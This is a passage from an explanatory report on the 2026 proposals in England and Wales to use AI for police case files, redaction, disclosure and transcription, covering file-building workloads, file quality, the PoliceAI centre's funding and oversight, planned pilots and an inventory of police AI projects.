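# AI for police case files and paperwork in the 2026 reforms in England and Wales

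## What a police case file is and why it takes so long

A case file is the bundle of statements, exhibits, summaries and schedules that police in England and Wales send to prosecutors, first for a decision on whether to charge a suspect and then, if the case goes on, for the trial. Officers put much of it together by hand. In January 2026 the UK government proposed that forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare files, remove personal details, transcribe recordings and review case material in hours instead of weeks. How much time these tools could save depends on how officers spend those hours now, and whether their output is good enough depends partly on the quality of the files officers produce without them.

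### Who investigates and who charges

Until 1986 the police both investigated and prosecuted crimes. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) then took over prosecutions, and after a 2001 review of the criminal courts it also took over the decision to charge in more serious cases. *Joint case building by the police and Crown Prosecution Service* (2025), by the inspectorates of the CPS (HMCPSI) and the police (HMICFRS), is the fullest recent account of how the two share the work. Police can still charge any minor offence that only a magistrates' court can try. They can also charge "either-way" offences, which a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can hear, but only if they expect a guilty plea and a sentence within the magistrates' powers. The CPS makes the charging decision in domestic abuse and hate crime cases, whatever the plea.

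The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, issues the guidance on what police must send. Its sixth edition includes the National File Standard, which lists the minimum contents of a file for each kind of case. A file needs less if the suspect will probably plead guilty. The sixth edition took effect at the end of 2020, together with new guidelines on disclosure from the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser. Disclosure is the duty to give the defence any material that might weaken the prosecution case or help the defence.

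The two documents moved a lot of work to the period before charge, a change that police and prosecutors call "front-loading". The hope was that more defendants would plead guilty early once they saw the evidence, and pilots gave that some support. But officers now build full files even for cases that never reach court. The Policing Productivity Review (2023), Alan Pughsley's independent review, quotes a calculation by Tim De Meyer of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which chief constables coordinate. Under the old rules, he calculated, 100 referrals to the CPS led to about 75 full files, because about a quarter ended without a charge. Now all 100 need a full file, an increase of about a third.

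### One assault, from the 999 call to the charging decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a man punches another outside a pub and breaks his tooth. Three people see it and one of them dials 999. The two officers who arrive are wearing body cameras. The victim's phone holds a week of threats from the man who hit him. The suspect says he was defending himself, and the police release him on bail while they investigate. This is an either-way offence and he denies it, so the CPS will decide whether to charge him.

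The paperwork begins before any officer arrives. A call handler opens an incident log, and the control room keeps the audio of the call. Police then record a crime, and an investigator, the "officer in the case", keeps a running log of enquiries and decisions. She takes written statements from the victim and the three witnesses, writes one of her own, and asks for medical evidence, which can take weeks or months to arrive. She records her interview with the suspect, and somebody has to turn the recording into a written record. In some forces, a criminal justice unit, the office that handles dealings with the CPS, transcribes it. The camera footage is stored on a separate multimedia system, where she extracts the relevant clips. She also writes a summary of the case for the prosecutor.

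Then she sorts the material into evidence and unused material. Evidence is what the prosecution will rely on in court: the statements, the clip of the aftermath, the threats and the dentist's notes. Unused material is everything else from the investigation that may be relevant. Here that might include the incident log, the second officer's footage and some messages in which the victim threatens the suspect back. She must list each relevant item on a disclosure schedule and describe it well enough for a prosecutor to judge whether the defence should have it. If she wrote only "phone download", the prosecutor would not know about those messages. In 2017 the two inspectorates found 22% of schedules inadequate, and officers had often listed items without explaining their contents.

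Police must send some unused material with the file even before charge. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, there is a presumption that the defence will receive certain items unless there is a good reason to withhold them. These include crime reports, investigation logs, custody records, incident logs, records of 999 calls, earlier accounts by witnesses, and anything that casts doubt on a witness, such as previous convictions. The pub assault will generate most of these. A case with a lot of digital material also needs an investigation management document, which is a 17-part form.

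The officer then redacts the material, which means masking personal and sensitive details before sharing it. She goes through the log, the crime report and the phone download for addresses, dates of birth and the names of people who have nothing to do with the assault. This takes patience and judgement, since a date of birth is irrelevant in a pub fight but can be essential in an offence against a child. The guidelines make exceptions where a suspect is in custody and needs an immediate decision, or where the volume of material would make redaction disproportionate. The man in this case is on bail, so she redacts. Police and prosecutors disagree about how much redaction data protection law requires before charge, which HMCPSI and HMICFRS called "the thorniest of issues".

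A supervisor should now review the whole file, judge the strength of the evidence and add comments. Many forces have a second checker, often called a "gatekeeper", who can send the file back or end the case. The file then goes to the CPS over a digital link. For years that link could not carry any document larger than one megabyte, so officers split or compressed medical records and phone data. The limit is now four megabytes for forces that adopt an agreed technical specification. Forces send video as web links, which CPS staff sometimes cannot open. A document with the wrong title goes into the wrong folder, and CPS staff may report it missing.

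At the CPS, administrative staff check that the required documents are present. A prosecutor reads the case only after this check, and considers whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The prosecutor can authorise a charge, decide on no further action, or send the officer an "action plan" requesting more material. The CPS allows itself 28 days for this when the suspect is on bail, and the 28 days start again after each action plan.

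### How many hours it takes

The Policing Productivity Review estimated that an investigator needs 14 hours to build a file in a case that is not complex. Its endnotes give estimates from four forces. Durham's was 23 hours, from a sample of 14 files, and Kent's was 21, from a survey. Leicestershire's was 7.3, from 42 files, and Merseyside's was 4.8, from 30. The review's figure matches the plain mean of the four, which gives Durham's 14 files as much weight as Leicestershire's 42. Weighting the three forces that sampled files by their number of files gives a mean of about nine hours. Both figures come from four forces at most, so neither is strictly a national average.

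The review estimated that 532,000 hours a year go into full files on which the CPS takes no further action. It started from 201,253 CPS decisions about individual defendants in 2022/23. A sample of 200 files averaged 1.12 defendants each, which implies 179,690 files. The CPS took no further action in 21.3% of cases, or 38,274 files. The review multiplied about 38,000 files by 14 hours each; at nine hours each, the total would be nearer 340,000. The estimate covers all the work of building a file, including disclosure, and no reform could recover all of that time, because a prosecutor needs something to read before dropping a case.

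The redaction figures come from a different sample, in which the NPCC looked at 80 files from 2020 and 99 from 2023 across five forces. The average number of unused items in a file rose from six to 16 between those years. The 2023 files held an average of 129 pages of text and 49 minutes of audio or video. Thames Valley Police used a rule of thumb that reviewing and redacting takes two minutes for a page and one and a half times the running length for a recording. At those rates, the average 2023 file would take 5.5 hours to review and redact.

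| Hours a year | Work counted | How the Policing Productivity Review reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 532,000 | Building whole files that ended in no further action | 14 hours × about 38,000 files |
| 210,000 | Redacting text, audio and video in those same files | 5.5 hours × 38,274 files |
| 770,000 | Redacting text in all files sent for a charging decision | 129 pages × 2 minutes × 179,690 files |
| 540,000 | Completing the investigation management document | 3 hours × about 180,000 files |

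These rows overlap, so adding them up would count many hours twice. The 210,000 hours of redaction concern the same files as the 532,000 hours. The 770,000 hours also include roughly 165,000 for the text of those files, but exclude audio and video, which would add about 220,000 hours across all files on the same assumptions.

The review also gives two figures for redaction time, one about twice the other. It puts redaction at about 20% of the 14 hours, which is 2.8 hours, but elsewhere at 5.5 hours. The difference may be partly because the NPCC's sample included complex cases and the 14-hour estimate did not.

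The estimate depends mostly on the rule of two minutes a page, and there is little evidence to test it against. The College of Policing's *Auto-redaction of text for transfer to the Crown Prosecution Service* (2023), a website entry about Bedfordshire Police, describes a detective who spent an entire shift redacting half of an 806-page document by hand. On a shift of eight to ten hours, that is 1.2 to 1.5 minutes a page, a little faster than the rule, but this is only one detective working on one document.

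The CPS raised a more serious doubt, telling HMCPSI and HMICFRS that the estimates did not appear to separate the time spent reviewing material from the time spent redacting it. The distinction matters for AI because a tool that masks every address in seconds saves only redaction time. An officer still has to read the phone download to find messages that help the defence.

The average time between an offence and a charge or summons rose from 14 days in 2016 to 44 in 2023, according to the Policing Productivity Review. For a good part of that time, the file is waiting in a queue rather than being worked on. In one force that the inspectors visited, files waited an average of ten weeks for a gatekeeper. The CPS's average time for a charging decision rose from 29.1 days in 2019 to 46 in September 2024. Software that drafts a schedule in minutes would do little to shorten these queues unless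 it also reduced the number of files sent back for correction.

### How good the files are now

The CPS sends many files back to the police. HMCPSI and HMICFRS examined 120 files from 12 forces and judged that only 40.6% met the National File Standard when police first submitted them, though the CPS had accepted 69.3%. The percentages fit a base of 101 files, the number with a relevant CPS check. Of these, 41 met the standard. CPS staff accepted 70, including 32 they should have sent back, and wrongly rejected three. Nine files went through the check three or more times.

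The checks inside the police were weak too. Supervisors should have rejected 59.7% of the files but rejected 38.7%. More than one file in five had no supervisor's comments, and where there were comments, almost half added nothing, often because they only repeated the facts of the case. Many supervisors told the inspectors they lacked the time to check files properly, and in one force inexperienced officers were checking each other's files. The main reasons for rejection, apart from documents that the CPS system had not correctly received, were missing exhibits and statements and incomplete disclosure schedules.

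Prosecutors did not do much better, failing in 70.7% of cases to ask for at least one thing the case needed. In 14% of cases they asked, before charge, for material the police had already sent. When police disputed a prosecutor's assessment of a file's quality, they won two thirds of the time, according to figures from December 2023. Prosecutors' assessments would therefore be an unreliable measure of the quality of AI-assisted files.

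The 40.6% figure is the obvious baseline for any AI tool, but with about 100 files, its margin of error is some ten percentage points either way. The inspectors left out cases with an expected guilty plea, which need thinner files, and chose only cases that had ended in a charge, so weak files that never led to one are missing. Most importantly, the figure measures whether a file met the standard for its contents, not how often an officer's summary misstates what a witness said, which is the error people worry about most with AI. A tool could therefore raise the share of compliant files while making the average file less accurate.

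The baseline is also becoming dated, as the inspectors examined the files between June and September 2023. The Crown Prosecution Service (2025) and the NPCC replied on the day of publication that the findings reflected fieldwork in 2022 and 2023 and that case building had improved substantially since. There has been time for such improvement. The inspectors acknowledged better relations at senior level but still found significant frustration among the officers and prosecutors doing the work. A year later, HMCPSI's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) still described the underlying problems as longstanding and called the findings relevant to the coming police reform.

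### Four terms for the software

Robotic process automation, the most ordinary of the technologies on offer, is software that follows fixed rules to copy, enter or file data, usually without learning from data. In the pub assault, it could copy the victim's details from the crime report into each form that needs them, or give every document the title that the CPS system requires. *Improving Police Productivity* (2024), the UK government's reply to the review, listed it among the technologies to fund, along with automatic redaction of audio and video and automated preparation of digital evidence for case files.

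Speech recognition could produce a first transcript of the suspect's interview, the 999 call or the camera footage, though speech is harder to transcribe when it is recorded on a noisy street outside a pub than in a quiet interview room.

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. An officer could give it the four statements and ask for a case summary, or give it the phone download and ask for every message relevant to self-defence. Unlike fixed rules, it can handle wording that nobody anticipated.

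A model can also hallucinate, meaning it produces output that sounds plausible but is false or has no basis in the source material. Suppose one witness heard the punch and turned round a second later. A model might write that she saw it, because summaries of assaults usually describe witnesses who saw the blow. The sentence would be fluent and in the right box on the form, and a supervisor who checks only that the summary is there would approve it.

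## What the government proposed in January 2026 and what it has done since

The Home Office's *From Local to National* (2026), the police reform white paper of 26 January, is mostly about the structure of policing. It proposes fewer forces than the present 43 in England and Wales, and a National Police Service to take over national work such as counter-terrorism. The main passage on AI is 17 paragraphs long, and much of it covers facial recognition and contact with the public. The plans for paperwork are short and do not specify any products.

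### The plans for paperwork

The central proposal is a National Centre for AI in Policing, or PoliceAI. In its first year the centre was to work on some of the heaviest administrative burdens: disclosure, analysing CCTV footage, producing case files, recording and classifying crimes, and translating and transcribing documents. The Home Office expected this to free six million police hours a year.

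Most of these tasks came up in the pub assault. A disclosure tool might go through the victim's phone download and draft descriptions for the schedule. A case file tool might write the summary for the prosecutor or flag that the dentist's notes are missing. Transcription software would produce the record of the suspect's interview. Classification means deciding which offence the punch counts as in the force's crime records, and it has to be right even if the case never reaches a prosecutor.

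The white paper also extends Home Office support for two kinds of software that many forces already have. By June 2026 the Home Office had helped 26 forces with software that partly automates the redaction of CCTV and body camera footage. It had also spent £10.1m helping 27 forces with robotic process automation, which it wants all 43 to have by the end of the Parliament. In February, the minister Lord Katz (2026) wrote to a fellow peer that some forces already used transcription to turn interviews and footage into text for case files.

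The government had not yet chosen most of the new tools when it announced them. In February, an MP asked which ones the Home Secretary would roll out, and the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), replied in *Police* that specific tools were still being investigated and developed.

By June the plan had changed and become more definite. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Home Office factsheet from the day before PoliceAI's launch, still put case files, disclosure, CCTV and crime records at the top of the first-year list. It now planned only pilots for transcription and translation, with a wider rollout "in future years". The list added the classification of images, retail crime and tool theft, and a full exploration of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which forces can get through their national Microsoft 365 agreement. The Home Office did not explain why transcription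 would come later, which is a little surprising because some forces were already using it.

The white paper's paragraphs on AI give no speed for reviewing a case, so the promise to review case material in hours instead of weeks does not come from them. The nearest wording in the June factsheet is that officers could find and deal with key information "in minutes rather than days". The Home Office gave no measurement to support this. The closest it came was citing a kidnapping case the next day in its launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Police used AI to review 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the case ended in an early guilty plea.

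One person watching 800 hours of footage at normal speed would need 20 working weeks, so "hours instead of weeks" would fairly describe that case. But it is a single investigation, and the Home Office did not name the force or indicate how much relevant footage the software missed. Searching footage also differs from building a file, where much of the time goes on judging what the material means for the case.

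### Where the £141m goes

Accounts of the budget differ because they count different things. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs in January about more than £140m for new technologies, according to Central FM's *Facial recognition technology to be rolled out nationally*. The next day, the police website Science & Technology in Policing gave a figure of £115m for the centre alone in its headline, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). *Police.AI*, by two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, puts the centre's budget at £125m, which matches no official figure. PoliceAI actually has £75m over three years.

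The government allotted £115m over three years to AI and automation in policing, including £75m for PoliceAI. It then added £26m for a national facial recognition system, bringing the total to £141m, given as "£140m" in the launch announcement.

| Spending | £ million | Part of the £115m? | Connection with paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoliceAI | 75 | Yes | Partial: the centre also works on deepfakes, abuse images and stolen goods |
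| Live facial recognition units and their coordination | 11.6 | Yes | None |
| Calls and other contact with the public | 16.5 | Probably | Slight: transcripts of calls |
| Audio-visual redaction and robotic process automation | About 12 | Yes | Direct |
| National facial recognition system | 26 | No, additional | None |

The £12m is an unofficial estimate, calculated by subtracting the three amounts above it from the £115m. It could be quite inaccurate, because the white paper gives most of its totals as "over" a round number, and the Home Office did not state that all of the £16.5m for public contact is part of the £115m, though the descriptions match closely.

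On these figures, about £12m is certainly for paperwork. If all of PoliceAI's budget also went on paperwork, the total would be about £87m, but the centre has other work to do, so the true figure is somewhere in between. The Home Office has not given one. £37.6m is for facial recognition alone, about three times what seems to be left for redaction and robotic process automation.

The Home Office had already put more than £50m into police AI in 2024-25 and 2025-26, for facial recognition and deepfake detection as well as redaction. In May 2026 it gave £9.3m to the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme, which offers forces translation and transcription tools. It is unclear whether this money is part of the £115m.

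Spread evenly, PoliceAI's £75m would be about £580,000 a year for each of the 43 forces, before the centre pays its own staff. That could cover a good deal of testing and some licences, but it would not go far if forces also had to replace their old records systems.

### What PoliceAI does and who controls it

PoliceAI began to form in April 2026 and formally opened on 10 June. It grew out of the NPCC's work on AI and has about 50 staff, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The College of Policing, the professional body that sets standards for police, hosts it.

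An AI lab will do the technical work. Its staff will test commercial and open-source models on UK police work, adjust them to improve accuracy, and write guides to writing effective prompts. They will also run a "sandbox", a separate environment where police can try a model on data before officers use it in real cases. They will build a new model from scratch only when nothing on the market is suitable.

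An "enablement" team helps forces use the tested tools. It can pay towards software licences, training and the cost of reorganising work, and it will arrange joint purchases with BlueLight Commercial, which handles national buying for the police. The centre's remaining function is strategy, oversight and coordination, which includes assessing which uses of AI deserve priority. As part of this work, the centre will publish a register of the tools forces use and the checks they made before using them.

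The centre will have limited oversight of forces, as nothing in its published remit allows it to order one to stop using a tool. It will not host the models officers use day to day, which will mostly run on individual forces' systems. Chief officers, rather than the centre, will remain responsible for ethical judgements about whether to use a tool and for operational decisions on what a model produces. The government's firmest demand on them is that it expects every chief constable to complete the register. It says it "will act" if they do not, but has not specified how.

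Suppose a force's AI case file assistant writes that a witness saw a punch when she only heard it. PoliceAI might have measured how often the tool makes such errors and advised officers on how to catch them. But the chief constable would be accountable for the decision to use the tool and for which checks the force required.

The centre's director reports to the chief executive and board of the College of Policing, who are accountable to the Home Secretary. The centre is funded by a grant under section 57 of the Police Act 1996, and the grant agreement sets annual objectives in line with the Home Secretary's priorities. The interim director is Alex Murray, who previously led the NPCC's work on AI.

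This arrangement falls short of what JUSTICE, a law reform charity, had asked for. JUSTICE had already recommended a national body of this kind, and its *Policing White Paper* (2026) welcomed the centre. But it wanted governance standards, public evaluations, impact assessments and continuing public involvement as well as a register, and above all it wanted the body to be independent.

PoliceAI is not independent in that sense. The Home Office pays for it, sets its objectives and has publicly promised large savings from the tools PoliceAI will test, so the staff have some incentive to find those tools good enough. Outside testing would reduce this worry. At the launch, the Home Office promised independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias, modelled on the National Physical Laboratory's testing of live facial recognition. It did not name anyone to do the same for case summaries or disclosure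 schedules.

The centre's position will change again if it moves into the National Police Service, as the government intends. The new service will be a police force that can set mandatory technology standards for other forces, so PoliceAI's advice could then become binding. The advice would also come from an organisation that presumably uses the same kinds of tools in its own investigations, which would make the independence that JUSTICE wants harder to achieve.

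### The argument for a national centre

Ministers mainly argue that a national centre avoids duplication. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Sarah Jones pointed out that most AI products rely on the same few underlying models, and argued that it would be pointless for each force to check these separately for accuracy and bias. She seems right about checking the models, and some forces could not afford to do it at all. But a single national test of the model cannot cover everything that affects the accuracy of a case summary, which also depends on the instructions the supplier builds around the model, the quality of the force's records, and whether a tired officer reads the result properly.

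Jones told her audience that AI "will never have a zero-error rate" and that models will always hallucinate, so the job is to keep mistakes rare and catch those that occur. Part of her answer was better training, including a centre of excellence for Copilot that PoliceAI will run with Kent Police and Microsoft.

Other supporters gave short endorsements in the Home Office's announcement. Blair Gibbs, director of the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, thought that PoliceAI could transform policing if it brought in outside experts and made fast decisions. Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments and favours wider use of AI, complained that some of the loudest voices had concentrated on the risks of innovation and neglected the opportunities. Wain has a point, because officers will keep spending hours on every file while the tools are delayed. Neither he nor Gibbs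 offered evidence that the paperwork tools work, though a press release would not normally include it.

Past national police technology projects give some reason to be wary of fast decisions. The RUSI researchers, Elijah Glantz and Pia Hüsch, cite the National Law Enforcement Data Service, the replacement for a police computer system that dates from 1974. The Home Office meant to have it running in 2020. By 2021 its cost had risen by 68%, to £1.1bn, and it was still not in operation when they wrote. Glantz and Hüsch still support buying AI centrally, because it should be cheaper and give forces more equal access, but they point out that a bad national purchase would affect every force.

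Glantz and Hüsch also see a conflict between improving AI and reducing paperwork. If officers record less, or record it carelessly, the tools will have worse data. They have mainly prediction tools in mind, but the problem applies to case files as well. If the officer in the pub case never wrote down that one witness had her back to the fight, a summarising tool could not include it.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, has serious doubts about the white paper, though not really about technology. In *A new national police force is the right move*, Cassia Rowland expects national data standards and infrastructure to improve police performance greatly. She objects to merging forces and to moving power over police priorities away from local areas. Rowland does not say so, but her objection about local power could also apply to AI if a national body obliged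 a force to adopt a tool that local leaders did not want.

### The pilots and the national rollout

PoliceAI's main test of paperwork tools is a set of large pilots in up to ten forces during the 2026-27 financial year. Officers in these forces are to use AI to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, and the government wants to extend the tools to all forces in 2027. The NPCC gave the same timetable for a tool that prepares case files and checks their quality. The quality check could catch missing exhibits and incomplete disclosure schedules, but it would be less effective at catching errors of fact.

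Andy Marsh, the chief executive of the College of Policing, had a more ambitious goal. He hoped AI could make preparing case files a "problem of the past" in two years, according to The Independent's *AI needs to be injected into police force 'like heroin into bloodstream'*.

Even the official timetable is tight. The pilots had not started when PoliceAI launched on 10 June. If they run until the financial year ends on 31 March 2027, the government will have nine months of 2027 left to study the results, choose tools, buy them and train officers across 43 forces. Jones was a little more cautious than her department's press release, telling the launch audience that the government would "look to scale" the tools over 2027.

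She also promised technical assessments of how well the AI performs in the pilots, which should help show whether a summary is accurate. To find out how much time the tools save, PoliceAI would need to compare officers who have them with similar officers without them, and none of the launch announcements mentions such a comparison. A day before the launch, the Home Office was still working out how to monitor and evaluate the centre.

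The June announcements did not name the pilot forces or the suppliers of the case file and disclosure tools. As of early December 2026, neither PoliceAI nor the Home Office appears to have published a list of either, or any results. Computer Weekly reported in July that the Home Office was still describing its funding for pilots as forthcoming. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reported that forces have also had to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. This may have delayed the pilots.

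The partners Jones named have other roles, which do not show whose software will draft disclosure schedules. Kent Police and Microsoft are working on Copilot, a general assistant rather than a dedicated tool for case files. Google is to help police find stolen goods on resale sites, and CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, is helping to produce the register. The consultancy Deloitte worked with the NPCC to design PoliceAI as an organisation.

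### The change of prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 (Johnstone, 2026, *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*). Government web pages from before the change now carry the label "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". They include *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, in which the Home Office promised in July to legislate for the use of AI in disclosure. The label records who was in office when the page was published, and does not mean that the new government has dropped the policy.

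Mahmood stayed on as Home Secretary. She told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 15 September that the case for police reform "remains unchanged" and that officials were well advanced in drafting a bill. The new government put more emphasis on devolution, and Burnham had overseen policing as mayor of Greater Manchester. Mahmood had asked the independent review of force boundaries to look at its evidence again in that light.

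In mid-November, the journalist Danny Shaw still wondered in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (2026) whether ministers would back away from reorganisation because of opposition. Two days later, Mahmood announced around 200 new Local Police Commands and confirmed that the National Police Service would go ahead (Home Office, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime*, 2026).

PoliceAI can go ahead however the argument about force boundaries is settled. The Home Office set it up early because it needed no new legislation, but its later move into the National Police Service must wait until that service exists.

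The funding is less certain. In June Jones described a three-year settlement with a minimum of £75m, and there is no sign that the new government has cut it. But the November announcement does not mention PoliceAI or its budget, and ministers could change a grant more easily than a legal duty. Most likely, both the plan and the money have survived, and the plan is more secure because Mahmood has publicly defended the wider reforms.

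On 25 November 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing, including the white paper's proposals and the risks of greater use of AI (*New inquiry*, 2026). Its chair, Karen Bradley, warned that new technology has often been harder to benefit from than its promoters suggested, and that errors can have serious consequences. The committee will accept written evidence until 3 February 2027, less than two months before the pilot year ends, so the Home Office may well decide on the national rollout before the committee reports.

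## The roughly 100 AI projects and what is known about them

About a week before the white paper came out, Andy Marsh, chief executive of the College of Policing, gave The Telegraph an interview about AI, and other outlets took a figure for the number of projects from it. McCaffrey (2026), in *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals*, wrote for GB News that forces were "currently testing around 100 AI-related projects". Biometric Update reported in *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* that police chiefs were "evaluating around 100 projects".

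Marsh's own words, which Biometric Update also quoted, were vaguer. He said that the College had "got across 1,400 innovative practices" that year, and that "somewhere in the region of 100 of them are AI-related". He said its job was to rigorously evaluate the ones that work and then spread them "like wildfire".

So the 100 are practices that the College knew about. Marsh did not say that anyone was evaluating all of them, and he described testing as the College's job rather than something chief constables were already handling. He also did not say that they were all meant for fighting crime, and "AI-related" could equally cover a chatbot for the human resources department. A list of 100 practices need not lead to any results, whereas 100 evaluations under way in January should have produced many by December.

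### How a practice enters the College's collection

The College's main public collection is its practice bank, a searchable website that opened in March 2023. Anyone from an organisation concerned with crime or community safety can submit an entry by filling in an online form about something they have put into practice. In *Practice bank to share interventions for policing and crime reduction* (2023), the College of Policing told contributors that their intervention "does not have to be evaluated yet". This is still the rule, although an entry should include some learning that others can use. College staff may ask for more information before publishing an entry, and they ask for an update 12 months later.

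Most entries have a label showing how much they have been tested, such as "untested", "evaluated locally" or "independently evaluated". On a rough count of the College of Policing's list in May 2026, about 290 of some 420 entries were labelled "untested". In the College's *College expands practice bank to help investigators identify new lines of enquiry*, staff called the bank "tried and tested", but that description fits at most a third of the entries.

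The original 2023 labels ("worked", "promising", "new/innovative" and "didn't work") were more useful in one way, because they separated successes from failures. The current labels show how much a practice has been tested but not how it turned out, so a tool that a force evaluated and found useless could have the same label as a success. Contributors also choose what to submit, and they are presumably less keen to write up their failures.

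Some entries have had a further check, called "smarter practice", in which experienced staff from the College, the NPCC, the police inspectorate and the police complaints watchdog review the activity together. Their approval means only that they consider the practice suitable for further testing, according to the College of Policing's *About smarter practice* (2023). None of the examples it lists is recognisably an AI tool. They include video calls with people who contact the police about non-urgent matters, and a scheme for dog owners.

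It is unclear which collection Marsh's 1,400 came from. The practice bank has about 400 entries. The College of Policing's *Centre for Police Productivity*, a page about the College's hub for new technology, counts more than 900 "productivity innovations", including those in the bank. By August 2026 the total was over 3,000 innovations from collections across policing, according to the College's *National innovation landscape*. Marsh's figure could be the total at some point between those two counts, though the College may have counted different things each time.

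Only a few of the bank's entries are recognisably about AI. The rest cover other subjects, such as a picture book for police officers' children and volunteers who help when a car hits a deer. Most of Marsh's 100 must therefore be in the wider collections, and the College does not appear to have published a list of those.

The Productivity and What Works board, a panel of senior figures, chooses which innovations get help to spread. Its choices once included AI and automated redaction. In August 2026 the College named only video response and Right Care Right Person (which concerns when police should leave a call to another agency) as current priorities. PoliceAI had opened by then and had probably taken over the AI work.

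### The projects by task

Without a list of the roughly 100 projects, the table gathers 13 that the College, ministers and the press have described separately. A few of these use software that is only loosely AI. The table leaves out dashboards and apps that seem only to display information.

| Task | Projects | Case paperwork? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Text redaction in Bedfordshire | Yes | Evaluated locally |
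| Transcription | A tool in the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme | Yes | Estimate of hours saved |
| Case summaries | None | Yes | None |
| Copying and entering data | Robotic process automation in Thames Valley, in West Midlands, and in Hampshire and Isle of Wight | Possibly | Evaluated locally in Thames Valley, otherwise untested |
| Procedural advice | AI assistants in Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police | Partly | College evaluation |
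| Video search | A system in two unnamed forces | Partly | Under test in January 2026 |
| Call handling | An automated system for public contact in Kent | No | Untested |
| Prediction | Knife crime in West Midlands, dangerous men in Cheshire and Merseyside, and a national crime map | No | Untested, study under way, and in development |
| Facial recognition | Searches of stored images in Cheshire and in West Yorkshire | No | Untested |

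Two of the 13 are clearly case paperwork, or seven if the robotic process automation, the assistants and the video search are included. The share is therefore between 15% and 54%, depending on what counts as paperwork. These 13 are not a random sample of Marsh's 100, and at least one, the Cheshire and Merseyside study, cannot have been among the projects running in January because it began in July. Nobody outside the College can work out from these 13 how many of the 100 concern case files.

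Whether the three automation projects count as AI for case files depends on how those terms are defined. Hampshire's software extracts information about risk from police records for staff who protect vulnerable people, which is paperwork but has little to do with prosecutions. West Midlands uses its software for repetitive administrative tasks, which may or may not include case files. Robotic process automation usually follows fixed rules, so a strict list of AI projects would omit all three.

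The assistants are used more directly in casework. In Greater Manchester, they give officers attending domestic violence calls quick access to criminal law and guidance, including what to do when each person accuses the other. Officers can also use them to prepare for interviews with suspects. In the pub assault, where the suspect says he was defending himself, an assistant might list questions relevant to self-defence. Better questions could avoid a second interview and another round of requests from the prosecutor, though the assistant would not write the file.

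"Evaluating" is also most accurate for this project. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, a project with the consultancy Crest Advisory and the two forces, began in July 2025 and was due to finish in March 2026, so it was running when Marsh gave his interview.

The video search system was supposed to find suspects in CCTV, phone and doorbell footage 60% faster. Biometric Update reported that two forces were still testing it, while McCaffrey wrote that it had already proved effective and was being fast-tracked. Searching footage could shorten the review of evidence for a case file, but the system's first use is to identify a suspect, and in the pub case the police already know who threw the punch.

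The row for case summaries has no named project. This is the most surprising row, because the Home Office put case files near the top of PoliceAI's first-year list. Case summaries are also where an invented detail would do the most damage. Forces may well have been trying summarising tools that they never submitted to the College.

Marsh himself had a different emphasis. McCaffrey reported that Marsh described three main uses of AI. One was predictive analytics, and the other two seem to have been assistants and video search. Marsh did expect AI to save "many tens of thousands, if not many hundreds of thousands, of hours" of paperwork and checking. The white paper a week later gave a far higher figure of six million hours a year, though Marsh may have been thinking only of the assistants.

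One of his ideas was to use prediction to find the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. The College of Policing's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data* is a study, with the computer company Dell and the Cheshire and Merseyside forces, of how to identify such men. It should finish in July 2027. In West Midlands, the force's own data scientists forecast where knife crimes are most likely over the next four weeks. The College acknowledges in its entry on the forecasting tool that its toolkit of research on crime reduction has no evidence on predictive tools of this kind, only on sending patrols to known hot spots. Because "the 100" includes projects like these, its success or failure would be a poor guide to how well AI handles a disclosure schedule.

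### Other attempts to count

According to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, most forces have bought AI with their own core budgets, and chief officers answer to local police and crime commissioners. This is a large part of why nobody has a complete national list of AI projects.

The Police Foundation's *Policing and artificial intelligence* (2025) is based on an online survey sent to the chief information officers of the 43 forces and interviews with 18 people, including police leaders, policy makers and civil liberties representatives. Chief information officers should know which systems their forces have bought, but may not know what police officers are doing with a general assistant such as Copilot. The research took place between March and September 2024, before PoliceAI existed, and the models available to forces have changed a great deal since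 then, so it is now mainly useful as history.

PROBabLE Futures, a four-year research programme that has a team at Northumbria University and involves the NPCC, has produced a more recent inventory. It found 70 AI tools that police had deployed, were trying out or were developing, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). In *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, Statewatch says it is highly likely that the researchers have missed others. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, is a critic of police AI, but it is surely right about this, since some tools will never have appeared in any public document.

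One product in 20 forces could count as one tool or as 20 projects, so the researchers did not necessarily find 70 of Marsh's 100. If each force is counted separately, the audio-visual redaction and robotic process automation that the Home Office has supported would come to 53 uses, before adding any transcription, assistants or facial recognition. A total of 100 therefore looks too low for a count of every use in every force, but could be about right for a count of distinct ideas.

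The Northumbria team also study what they call the "chaining" of AI systems, where one system feeds another. In the pub case, speech recognition might turn the 999 call into text, a language model might summarise the text, and a third tool might use the summary to draft an entry in the disclosure schedule. If the first tool transcribes "he hit him" as "he hit me", the transcript makes the caller a victim, and the mistake carries through to the summary and the schedule entry. Each tool might have done well in its own test, and an inventory of tools would not show that the three depend on each other.

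### The public register

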